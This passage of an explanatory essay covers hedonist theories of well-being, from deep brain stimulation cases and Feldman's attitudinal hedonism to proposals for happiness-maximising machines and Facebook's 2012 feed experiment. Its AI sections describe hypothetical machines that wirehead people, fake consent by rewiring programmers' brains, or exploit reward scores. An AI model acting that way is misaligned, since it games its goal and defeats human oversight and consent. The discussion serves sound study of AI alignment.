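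There were medical reasons for caution. Haq, Foote and colleagues describe a young woman who became manic after stimulation of the same region for the same disorder, and people in a manic state often feel wonderful while they ruin their finances or their marriages. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered stimulation for depression, told Frank that people with electrodes in the reward system would end up demanding more and more current. Portenoy's patient, with her ulcerated finger, shows that this can happen. The danger seems to depend on where the electrode is. Schlaepfer, who stimulates a different part of the reward system, said he had never seen even mild mania in his patients there, and that too much current at worst made them tingle, as if from too much coffee.

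Synofzik and his colleagues objected to raising a person's happiness with electrodes because nobody had shown it to be beneficial and the system and operation cost at least $70,000, though they did not think it necessarily unethical. That is a good argument against operating on healthy people, but it applies much less to a man who already had the electrodes, for whom a higher setting would mainly have run down a $5,000 battery sooner. He made his request at 3 volts, when he felt fine and could remember what 4 volts had been like, so it was not simply an effect of the higher voltage.

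A patient's consent lets a doctor treat him but doesn't oblige the doctor to provide whatever he asks for, so Synofzik was entitled to refuse. That doesn't settle whether the refusal was good for the man. A hedonist would have wanted to find out, perhaps by trying a slightly higher setting for a few weeks with frequent checks. The refusal also had a drawback by her standard, because the man stopped seeing the people who could have noticed if something went wrong.

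The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whom his team had operated on for obsessive-compulsive disorder. She still had her symptoms, but she suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave the settings alone. He said he switched the device off because his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy. Mayberg holds much the same view of her own work, which she describes as bringing patients "from minus 10 to 0". This is a reasonable limit on a profession, but it doesn't show that the woman was better off afterwards. On hedonist grounds she was probably worse off, unless the happiness would have faded or turned into mania.

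Elevated mood remains a side effect that doctors have to manage, as in the Parkinson's disease case that Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues report in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024). No drug or device in use in 2026 gives healthy people lasting happiness on demand. Some doctors, however, use the side effect to adjust the stimulation. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* (2023) explains that a sudden smile or a burst of mirth may help them choose which contact on the electrode to use and how much current to send through it. Two-thirds of the contacts produce no such response, and a smile can be a direct effect of the current, so it is an uncertain guide to how the patient feels.

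## Attitudinal hedonism, from 2002

Philosophers call being pleased about something attitudinal pleasure, to distinguish it from having a pleasant sensation. For example, a writer who is pleased that a magazine has accepted her story may stay pleased through a headache. By contrast, a current through an electrode can make a patient laugh at nothing in particular. The American philosopher Fred Feldman built a version of hedonism on attitudinal pleasure in a 2002 paper, which he later expanded into a book, *Pleasure and the good life* (2004). In the book, he rejects every form of hedonism based on pleasant sensations and defends attitudinal hedonism, the view that well-being consists in attitudinal pleasure and its opposite.

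Feldman had looked for a feeling that all pleasures share and concluded that there isn't one. He held that they have an attitude in common instead, since the same attitude, like belief, can be about any number of things. On his view, a sensation is pleasant only because the person feeling it is pleased to feel it. Heathwood (2006) points out in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that this explains how a burn that would torment most people can be a pleasure for a masochist, who is pleased to feel it.

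The theory keeps Bentham's intensity and duration but applies them to the attitude. If someone is pleased about something with strength s for a time t, the episode is worth s × t to her. If she is displeased, it is worth −(s × t). The value of her life is the sum of all the episodes:

V = s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ + s₃t₃ + …

Feldman's example is Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasant sensations. He gets it and is pleased that he has it. A hedonist who counted only sensations would have to say that Stoicus has a poor life, although he is satisfied with it and has everything he wants. On Feldman's theory, if Stoicus is pleased about the quiet with strength 3 for five hours, and a barking dog then displeases him with strength 4 for half an hour, his afternoon is worth (3 × 5) − (4 × 0.5) = 13. Epicurus might have had this kind of life in mind when he praised freedom from pain and trouble.

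Feldman counts only pleasure that people take in something for its own sake. If a man with toothache is pleased about his dental appointment only because it will end the pain, that pleasure does not count. Feldman applies the same rule to happiness, and *On Feldman's Theory of Happiness* (2009) argues that he has no strong reason to exclude such pleasures there. A defender could answer that the man already takes pleasure, for its own sake, in the fact that the pain will soon end, so counting his pleasure about the appointment would count the same pleasure twice.

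The theory also gives hedonists a new reply to Crisp's story of the long-lived oyster. The oyster feels a faint warmth, but it is hard to believe that it is pleased about anything. If it isn't, its life is worth nothing to it, however long it lasts. The same may be true of a newborn baby, though, which is much harder to accept.

### Adjusting for what the pleasure is about

Because attitudinal pleasure is always about something, its value can depend on what it is about. Feldman developed several versions of hedonism on this basis, each designed to meet a standard objection. Each version multiplies s × t by a further number.

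Truth-adjusted hedonism discounts pleasure in what is false:

V = s × t × k,

where k is 1 if the thing is true and some fraction n if it is false. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, takes n to be well below 1. Consider Kagan's deceived businessman, with invented numbers. In a typical week, he is pleased that his family loves him (strength 5 for 10 hours), that his colleagues respect him (3 for 10 hours) and that his roses are doing well (2 for 10 hours). Without any adjustment, his week is worth 50 + 30 + 20 = 100. But only the roses are really doing well, so if n is 0.1, his week is worth 5 + 3 + 20 = 28. A man with the same beliefs, all of them true, would have a week worth 100.

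Desert-adjusted hedonism discounts pleasure in things that don't deserve it:

V = s × t × d,

where d is 1 for something that fully deserves to please us and lower for something that doesn't. Suppose a man enjoys his rival's humiliation with strength 8 for two hours. Without adjustment, this is worth 16 to him. If d is 0.25, it is worth 4. Some philosophers would make d negative, because they agree with Franz Brentano that pleasure in the bad is itself bad. If d is −1, the man's enjoyment is worth −16, and a guest who spoiled his fun after an hour would be doing him a favour.

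Altitude-adjusted hedonism is a relative of Mill's view. It gives extra value to pleasure in moral, intellectual or aesthetic matters:

V = s × t × a,

where a is larger for higher things. G. E. Moore compared a drunkard who is intensely pleased with breaking crockery to a man who appreciates everything that is exquisite in *King Lear*. If both are pleased with strength 6 for three hours, and a is 1 for crockery and 3 for *King Lear*, the drunkard's evening is worth 18 and the other man's is worth 54. The drunkard can catch up by breaking crockery for nine hours, so this version has the same trouble with very long low pleasures as any reading of Mill that uses a fixed rate of exchange.

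The versions disagree about the cases that trouble hedonists most:

| Who is pleased, and about what | No adjustment | Truth | Desert | Altitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The businessman, about his family's love | full value | reduced | full value | full value |
| A cruel man, about his rival's pain | full value | full value | reduced or negative | probably reduced |
| Someone in Nozick's tank, about writing a great novel | full value | reduced | full value | full value |
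| Someone on an electrode, about how it feels | full value | full value | probably reduced | reduced |

Adjusting for truth doesn't reduce the value of cruel pleasure, since the rival really is in pain, or of the electrode user's pleasure, since she is pleased about a feeling that she really has. Someone who objects to all four cases therefore needs more than one adjustment. Even then, a life of false pleasures in the tank can be better than a real one. If n is 0.1, it is better once it contains more than ten times as much pleasure, and only setting n at 0 prevents this.

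It can also be hard to tell exactly what someone is pleased about. Berkovski describes eating what seems to be cheesecake but is really cleverly prepared chicken. The eater is mistaken if he is pleased to be eating cheesecake, but not if he is pleased to be having that taste. Similarly, the businessman may be pleased that his wife loves him, or only that his evenings at home are warm and cheerful, which is true. He may never have asked himself which it is, yet the value of those evenings could differ tenfold depending on the answer.

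### Feldman's own position

Feldman offers these versions to people who find the objections convincing, but he adopts none of them as his own account of how well a life goes. According to a critical review of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he thinks that people who object to false pleasures are looking at the life as observers when they should imagine living it. On this view, there is nothing more to count if the deception never disturbs the businessman, and hedonism already counts his distress if it does.

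This reply is less persuasive than it looks. A critic can imagine the businessman's contentment as vividly as anyone and still think he is missing something, because her objection is that he can't see what is wrong with his life. Heathwood has a better explanation of her reaction, which is that the deceived life ranks high in well-being but low on other scales, such as dignity or achievement, and people confuse the scales. That may well be true of achievement, but it is less convincing about the children who despise their father, since most people would say that their contempt is bad for him, and not just that it makes his life less impressive.

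Some philosophers distrust the example itself. In *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, Weijers (2017) warns that many imaginary cases, especially unrealistic ones, mislead people. A lie on this scale would usually come out, or at least change how the liars behave. But Berkovski rightly answers that life is short and some lies outlast the people who believe them, so this case takes much less imagination than one involving a tank.

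Feldman has more sympathy for the desert-adjusted version, but suspects that critics of base pleasures are projecting their own tastes onto the people in the examples. This suspicion is fair for the pleasure of breaking crockery, but it doesn't explain why people object to cruel pleasures. Someone who feels a little of the same spite can still think it is bad to enjoy it.

Feldman does adjust for desert when he evaluates whole worlds. The philosopher W. D. Ross asked readers to compare two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other it is the reverse. Most people think the first world is better. Feldman agrees, so he counts pleasures and pains for more or less in a world's value depending on whether the people who have them deserve them. He can therefore say that Ted Bundy's enjoyment was good for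 Bundy but did little or nothing to improve the world. The review objects that hedonists have traditionally taken the value of a world to be the total value of the lives in it. Feldman does depart from that tradition, but this doesn't change his account of well-being.

### Whether the adjusted versions are hedonism

Moore had argued that Mill abandoned hedonism when he made the value of pleasure depend on its quality, and the same objection can be made to Feldman's adjustments. Feldman replies that only pleasures and pains have basic value on every version of his theory. Truth and desert affect how much a pleasure is worth, but they have no value by themselves.

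Berkovski asks why a true pleasure should be worth more than a false one. It can't be because it is more pleasant, since the businessman and his undeceived counterpart are equally pleased. The only explanation left is that being right is itself good, in which case pleasure is not the only source of value. Feldman has suggested that we could treat what a person is pleased about as part of the pleasure, so that the two men have different pleasures. Berkovski compares this to redefining "desk" to mean a desk together with the phone on top of it, which would change the meaning of the word but not the desk. He concludes that adjusted hedonism is indistinguishable from anti-hedonism. He finds a forerunner of the adjusted view in Aristotle, who rejected hedonism and held that pleasure in a bad activity is bad.

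He slightly overstates this. On an ordinary objective list theory, knowledge or friendship can benefit someone who takes no pleasure in it, but on Feldman's adjusted versions it can't, because they multiply the amount of pleasure, which here is zero. This makes them resemble the hybrid view on which friendship is good for people when they enjoy it, and Heathwood calls such theories hybrids of hedonism and an objective list. They also fail Bramble's definition, which requires two people whose lives feel the same to be equally well off. Feldman's unadjusted theory comes closer to meeting it, because it ignores whether a belief is true, but it also gives the businessman his 100 points and the cruel man his 16. So a hedonist can use Feldman's adjustments to escape the standard objections only by giving up the claim that pleasure alone is good for people.

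### Being pleased and getting what one wants

Feldman treats being pleased as a basic attitude, but Heathwood thinks it consists of two others, desire and belief. On Heathwood's view, a person is pleased for its own sake that something is so if and only if she wants it to be so for its own sake and, at the same time, believes that it is. The belief can be false, as when Al Gore was delighted for a while at having won the 2000 US presidential election, which he had not won.

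Heathwood argues that being pleased can't be a basic attitude because it always involves belief. Nobody can be pleased that her team won unless she thinks it did. If being pleased and believing were separate attitudes, it would be mysterious that the first never occurs without the second. The connection is easy to explain if belief is part of being pleased, just as every bachelor is male because being male is part of being a bachelor.

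Heathwood's account has to explain why people sometimes get what they want without enjoying it. In his example, he wants to floss his teeth and knows that he is flossing, but he takes no pleasure in it. He explains that he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth, so this is not the kind of desire his account requires.

On Heathwood's account of pleasure, a revised desire theory of well-being is the same theory as Feldman's hedonism. Heathwood starts from the simple desire theory, on which people do well when they get what they want, and first limits it to desires they still have. Someone who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before, does not benefit from rock and roll. Heathwood then adds that a satisfied desire benefits people only when they believe it is satisfied. If Derek Parfit meets a stranger with a fatal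 disease, hopes he will recover and never hears of him again, the stranger's recovery does not make Parfit's life better. Finally, Heathwood drops the requirement that the belief be true, so that people are well off to the extent that they believe they are getting what they want.

This theory can handle a puzzle about a guilty man who wants to be badly off and takes a dull, exhausting job to punish himself. He gets what he wants, so a desire theory might seem to imply that he is well off. Heathwood replies that being bored involves wanting to do something else, so the man's days are full of frustrated desires. His satisfied desire to be badly off can't outweigh them, because if it did, he wouldn't be badly off and the desire would no longer be satisfied.

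Many desire theorists will reject this merger of their theory with hedonism. They can say that the businessman is badly off because he wanted a faithful wife and didn't have one, an explanation they would lose if it were enough for him to believe he had one. Heathwood acknowledges that this disagreement may be what divides the two camps. He has shown that they can agree if desire theorists stop requiring that what a person wants actually happen, which is a large concession.

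His account of being pleased is also open to doubt. A deeply depressed mother may want her children to be well, know that they are, and still not feel glad about it. According to the review, the medieval philosopher William of Ockham used the example of a depressed person to separate pleasure from the attitudes that usually come with it. Heathwood could say that the mother is still pleased, or that she no longer really wants her children to be well, but neither is easy to believe.

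### Being pleased without feeling anything

Feldman would have less trouble with the depressed mother, because he does not define being pleased in terms of desire. But he thinks people can be pleased about something without feeling anything. This lets him count the quiet satisfactions of people like Stoicus as pleasures. Critics object that a pleasure nobody feels is not a pleasure, and that the theory has lost what made hedonism attractive. If two people's lives could feel the same while only one of them was pleased, even the unadjusted theory would fail to meet Bramble's definition.

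Peter de Marneffe raised a related objection in 2003 using Mr Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*. He argued that attitudinal hedonism is false because it implies that Spock, who never enjoys anything, can't be well off or badly off, when he clearly can be. *What is Good for Spock?* (2019), a defence of Feldman, notes that Serena Olsaretti thought this took too narrow a view of attitudinal pleasure, and that Feldman's book includes being glad, contented or satisfied with one's life as well as enjoyment. Spock can presumably be satisfied that he has done his duty. This answers de Marneffe, but only by defining attitudinal pleasure so broadly that it looks more like approval than pleasure.

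If a pleasure need not be felt, its strength and duration are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a theory has to explain the intensity of a pleasure without mentioning how intense it feels. Heathwood can appeal to the strength of a desire, but Feldman needs some other measure. Duration is even harder to explain. Suppose a woman is mildly pleased, with strength 1, that her daughter is healthy. If she is pleased about it all year, day and night, that is worth 8,760 points, while sixteen hours of ecstasy at strength 10 are worth only 160. Feldman could count only the times when she is thinking about her daughter. But then Stoicus, who spends his quiet afternoons reading and dozing, would gain well-being only from the few minutes when he reflects on how quiet it is.

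Cheerful moods about nothing in particular are a serious problem for Feldman, because a person's usual mood strongly affects how her life feels. He must either find something that every good mood is about or leave much of ordinary happiness out of his theory of well-being.

The review also uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a person is pleased that she is riding a horse but does not enjoy the ride. On Feldman's account, enjoying the ride is being pleased that she is riding, so she would have to be both pleased and not pleased about the same thing. Feldman could answer that she is pleased only because riding is good exercise, not for its own sake. That covers most such cases. But someone who has dreamed of riding since childhood might be delighted, for its own sake, to be riding at last, and still find every minute uncomfortable and frightening.

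### Being pleased about trivial things

Suppose a device alters a man's brain so that, for the rest of his life, he is delighted whenever he looks at a paper clip, and he has plenty of paper clips. Feldman's unadjusted theory implies that he is very well off. So does Heathwood's version, since the man wants to be looking at paper clips and believes that he is.

Feldman's remark about projecting our tastes is most convincing here. Someone who had loved paper clips since boyhood and built up a fine collection would strike most people as odd but not unfortunate. If the altered man seems worse off than the collector, the triviality of paper clips can't be the reason, since both men are pleased about the same thing. The difference between them is that someone gave the altered man his pleasure in paper clips.

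None of the adjusted versions captures that difference, because they depend only on what a person is pleased about, not on how he came to be pleased about it. The altered man would get a low score for his paper clips, but if the device had made him delight in Bach, he would score as highly as someone who had come to love Bach by listening. L. W. Sumner's theory fits the case better, because it counts a person's happiness towards his well-being only if it is authentic, which requires him to be informed and his values to be his own. Berkovski objects that this also brings in something good besides pleasure. A hedonist who wants to avoid that can say the device harmed the man only if he would have had more pleasure in his life without it.

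## Plans for machines that make people happy, from 2001

Some computer scientists have seriously proposed machines whose purpose would be human happiness. The best-known plan is by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Hibbard expected machines to become far more intelligent than people within about a hundred years, and asked what should guide them. He rejected laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and he feared that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes. Learning requires values that encourage some behaviour and discourage the rest, as food and pain do in animals. Hibbard wanted the machines' basic value to be love, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and prosper.

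He planned this in two stages. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that behaviour would be strengthened when it made people look happy and weakened when it made them look unhappy. The machines would also learn to predict people's happiness, so that they could take future happiness into account as well as present happiness.

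Hibbard warned against reducing these values to a single number such as average happiness, because the machines might then cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people are at 7 and one is at 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 if the unhappy person dies. He wanted the machines to resemble a mother, who values each child and gives most attention where it is needed. But the kind of learning he had in mind needs a score, so he had to express this care as a number. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) suggested putting the least happy people first and continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the death in the example lowers the average to 6.3.

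This removes the reason to kill, but it isn't a hedonist measure of well-being, since the dead feel nothing. A hedonist thinks death harms a person by taking away the pleasure she would have had, so someone who faces only misery loses nothing by dying. Hibbard admitted that people who can't be made happy were a difficult case, and hoped that a super-intelligent machine would be able to make everyone happy.

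### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Hibbard's plan would be fatal. In May 2003 he objected on a mailing list that a drug he called "euphoride" or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would meet the machine's goal. He argued that the machine would seem to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with dolls.

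Hibbard (2003) replied that a machine like that would only be reacting to immediate stimuli, which has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to the way a baby's simple liking for milk and warmth grows into love for its mother. He also said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

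This example counts against his plan. If he valued the sound for itself, a good recording would satisfy him. It wouldn't, because he cares about his wife and values the sound only as a sign of how she is. His plan makes the sound the basic value, and he expects care for the person to develop from it. But a machine with a better model of the world would also find easier ways to get the sound.

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter in which he asked whether a machine trained to recognise smiling people would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky (2006) answered that any computer can tell the two apart, since the pictures are different strings of ones and zeros, but he doubted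 that the machine would classify them as people want it to.

In a small example, pictures are made of three dots, each black or white, so there are 8 possible pictures and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If a teacher labels five of the pictures, 2³ = 8 of those ways still fit every label, and they differ on the other three pictures. A more powerful computer can't tell from the labels which of the 8 is right, because all of them fit. Which one it learns depends on the patterns its learning method favours. With real photographs, far more ways of sorting would fit the labels.

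Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008), on the site Read the Sequences, illustrates this with a story he had often heard but never traced to a source. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, but they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a machine too weak to make microscopic faces would never encounter one in training, so nobody would correct how it classified them. Yudkowsky argued that once the machine could make them, the enormous number of tiny smiles would outweigh people's frowns.

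By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that the machine should keep learning what happiness is from people's agreement, and that its other behaviour should be rewarded according to people's current definition of happiness. Hibbard (2006) disowned the hard-wired version during the exchange. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because a machine could also mass-produce little objects that say "Yes, that's happiness!" The change helps a little, since people could correct mistakes that appear gradually, but it stops helping once the machine can manufacture the agreement.

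Yudkowsky was right that intelligence alone doesn't determine what a machine counts as a smile. His argument shows that a machine could classify tiny faces as smiles, but not that it probably would. Learning methods strongly favour some patterns over others, and engineers can choose the methods and add training examples.

### Pleasure centres left on

In June 2006, Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, raised an objection that better recognition of smiles would not have answered. Hibbard had said that a fair test of his plan required a machine that recognised people and their emotions as accurately as any human, kept relearning how to do so, and modelled what gives each person long-term happiness. Powell replied that such a machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on.

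Hibbard (2006) answered that not all happiness is drug-induced ecstasy, and that the machine should value signs of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure. Powell wrote that "latching on the pleasure centers *is* long term life satisfaction", and added that the machine could otherwise switch on the satisfaction centres. Hibbard said most people wouldn't recognise anyone in that state as satisfied. They see satisfaction in people who are active and have love, meaningful work and curious conversation, he said, and the machine would learn to do the same. He asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about what makes them happy.

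The critics allege two different faults. Yudkowsky uses the tiny faces to argue that smiles are a bad proxy for happiness. No hedonist would want a galaxy of smiling dolls, since dolls feel nothing, and a better detector of happiness might solve the problem. Powell argues that happiness itself is the wrong goal. A better detector would make that problem worse, because a machine that measured pleasure perfectly would discover how effectively the electrode produces it. Euphoride could illustrate either fault, depending on whether people who take it feel good or only look as if they do.

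A quantitative hedonist can agree with Yudkowsky about the dolls. She can object to Powell's machine only if the current produces craving without much enjoyment, as it may have done in Portenoy's patient, or shortens lives that would otherwise have contained more pleasure. Hibbard's reply relies on what other people recognise as a satisfied life, so it is not hedonist. By that standard, a woman with no love or work in her life would not count as satisfied, even if she felt exactly as satisfied as someone who had both.

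In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted to a different mistake. He had realized that a machine rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. The device did this to the man with the paper clips. A detector wouldn't catch it, since the modified people really would be satisfied. Hibbard also called the smiley-face argument moot.

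Hibbard's later design tries to prevent this by having people at one time judge outcomes at another, so the machine couldn't win approval by altering the people of the future (Hibbard, 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*). The machine would learn a model of each person and use it to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. According to *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), it would then apply a function that gives extra weight to gains for dissatisfied people. If this were the square root, for example, raising one person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.13 to the total, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only 0.05. This design aims at what people prefer, whether or not it pleases them. In his 2014 book, Hibbard hopes that people will use such machines to find meaning in science and avoid "a hedonistic dead end".

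### Bostrom's examples

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure "perverse instantiation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The machine achieves the goal as its makers stated it, but in a way they would hate. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the makers rule that out, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If the goal is to make people happy, it could put electrodes in their pleasure centres. It could also copy their minds into computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay one blissful minute for ever.

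Hedonists can object to the first two examples as strongly as anyone, because both involve a bad proxy, but they can't object so easily to the replayed minute. If the copies are conscious and feel each replay afresh, a quantitative hedonist has to count every repetition, just as she has to count every year of the oyster's life. She might doubt that the copies are the same people as the originals, but that would only mean the machine had pleased different people from the ones it was meant to please.

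Bostrom anticipated the reply that a super-intelligent machine would know better. He wrote that it may understand that its programmers didn't intend the result, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they had in mind. Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* attacks such stories, including one by the psychologist Gary Marcus in which a computer puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore points out that engineers routinely build in sanity checks, and that a machine could be required to consult its programmers before acting on a strange conclusion. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and worried that the machine would rewire the programmers' brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why it would do this before asking permission.

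His question is good if the check covers every action. But a machine that needs permission for everything no longer simply maximises happiness. The engineers would also have to use examples to teach it another concept, real consent.

### Jeremy

While Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that nobody could build, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen wrote a simple program called Jeremy. It applies hedonistic utilitarianism to individual actions, as Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. Gips had observed in *Towards the Ethical Robot* that the ethical part of such a system is only the function that scores situations, and that predicting what an action will do is extremely difficult, a task Jeremy leaves to its user.

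Jeremy's user enters an action and the name of a person it affects. She chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from very pleasurable (2) to very displeasurable (−2), and one of three likelihoods, which count as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. She repeats this for each person and each action. The program multiplies each pleasure value by its likelihood, adds the results for each action, and displays the action with the highest total.

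Suppose the user asks about the rejected writer and her friend. The user enters praise as very likely to be very pleasurable for the writer, and somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for the friend, who will share the later disappointment. The user enters going through the draft as very likely to be somewhat displeasurable for the writer, and somewhat likely to be somewhat pleasurable for the friend.

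| | Writer | Friend | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praise the story | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Go through the draft | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | −0.3 |

Jeremy recommends praising the draft, whereas Bentham's full procedure recommended going through it. The user entered only how the writer would feel that evening, and the program has no separate input for what happens in the spring. Of Bentham's seven circumstances, it keeps intensity, certainty and extent. Leaving out nearness is no loss, but the program also leaves out the chances that other pleasures or pains will follow. The general form of the rule multiplies intensity by duration as well as probability, but the program's input screen has no field for duration. A careful user could include all this in her estimate, but she would then be doing most of Bentham's calculation in her head.

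The five-point scale also causes problems. If an action would very probably annoy three people slightly, Jeremy scores it at −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. If another action would very probably leave one person in agony, Jeremy scores it at −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, so it ranks the second action higher.

The program's makers claimed that a machine given the right data could follow the theory at least as well as people do, because it calculates strictly and impartially. They abandoned the theory because it could require killing one person to save five. They turned to W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, which can conflict. They built a program that learned to weigh three medical duties. This was a reasonable response to their objection, but the objection is about how to treat people, so it doesn't count against hedonism about well-being.

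### Models that score pleasantness

Jeremy depends on a person to estimate the pleasure. Later researchers trained models to make the estimates. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, collected short descriptions of everyday situations, written and compared by paid online workers. In each pair, one situation was more pleasant for the person in it. The researchers used nearly 14,000 pairs to train language models to give each situation a score, U, so that

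P(A is more pleasant than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

If a picnic scores 3 and a picnic with wasps scores 1, the model gives an 88 per cent chance that the first is more pleasant. When the model gives the worse situation a higher score, training adjusts both scores towards the correct order.

On new pairs, the best model chose the more pleasant situation about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a harder set, from which the researchers had removed easy examples, it was right about 67 per cent of the time. Language models have improved a great deal since 2020, so these figures are a poor guide to what they can do now.

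The method has limits that better models won't remove. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore have no neutral point, which Edgeworth's sum requires, and can't be used to determine whether a bad afternoon is worse than no experience at all. The size of a gap between scores also doesn't reliably measure a difference in pleasure. Almost everyone would rather find two coins than one, so training pushes those scores far apart, although the second coin adds very little pleasure. The labels record what readers think a situation would be like, which can differ from how it feels.

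Mantas Mazeika and colleagues extended the idea to video in *How Would the Viewer Feel?* (2022), using more than 60,000 clips. People reported which emotions the clips aroused in them and, for some clips, which were more pleasant to watch. The researchers adapted models that other teams had trained mainly to recognise actions and objects, and found that these could learn to predict the viewers' responses, though with clear room for improvement. The models predict how viewers feel, and viewers may laugh at a clip of a man who breaks his wrist falling off his bicycle. A machine that used these scores as its goal would choose pleasant videos and count the man's injury only if it upset the audience.

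Researchers have since used such models more often to restrain a system than to give it a goal. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues used a model trained on moral judgements from the same collection to steer programs that play text adventure games away from harmful actions. Chatbot developers apply much the same formula as the pleasantness models to people's choices between two answers.

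### The fears and today's training

The argument over tiny faces assumed that a machine would learn what happiness is from a limited set of labelled examples. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of text before anyone trains them on ratings, and any current chatbot can explain why a galaxy of microscopic smiley faces would contain no happy people. This supports Hibbard's expectation that a capable system would tell smiley faces from happy people. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats his complaint that reducing happiness to a number of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

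Yudkowsky, however, worried about what the score rewards, and the evidence supports him on that point. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) that image classifiers could label a pattern resembling television static as a familiar animal with over 99 per cent confidence. The classifiers did well on ordinary photographs but failed when the researchers searched for images that would score highly. Training also searches for high scores, so it can find similar errors in the model that does the scoring. Researchers call the result reward hacking, and *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that it reproduces many of the classic problems with utilitarianism.

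Today's training also differs from Hibbard's plan because he wanted the machine to value the detector's output itself. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both imagined a machine that plans how to get as much of that output as possible. A chatbot is shaped by a score in training, but that score is normally absent once people are using the chatbot. It keeps habits that earned high scores, but that doesn't mean it is pursuing the score. It might pursue something similar, especially as developers train systems to plan and act over longer periods, but the early arguments don't show that it must.

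Powell's objection doesn't depend on how developers train the machine. Today's methods may give some protection, though, because a model that learns the word "happy" from ordinary writing learns a meaning that includes friends, work and some contact with the truth. If developers asked such a system to make people happy, it would probably not start by stimulating their brains with electrodes, because it would be following the common idea of a good life, which is not hedonism. Developers who wanted a strictly hedonist machine would have to train that idea out of it and train it to aim only at how people feel.

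## Feeds and assistants trained on clicks and approval, from 2012

The systems that affect the most people's moods today are optimized for things that are easier to record than feelings. Social networks rank posts by what users are likely to click on or reply to, and chatbot developers train their models partly on what users approve of. But Facebook once deliberately changed the emotional content of users' feeds.

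### Facebook's altered feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts that users' friends had written. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported the effects on 689,003 people who used the site in English. Facebook already chose which posts to put in the News Feed, the list users see when they log in, because friends write more than anyone can read. During the experiment, the software also left out some posts containing a positive word for one group of users, and some containing a negative word for another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user, of being left out of any one viewing. Users could still find it on the friend's own page, and private messages were unaffected.

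Each experimental group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The share had to differ between the two control groups because 46.8 per cent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 per cent a negative one.

The researchers then counted the positive and negative words the users themselves wrote that week. The table shows the changes in percentage points, as a share of all the words a person wrote.

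| Posts removed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People shown fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effects were tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and the researchers could detect them only because each group had about 155,000 people. They argued that small effects matter on such a large site, and estimated that the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

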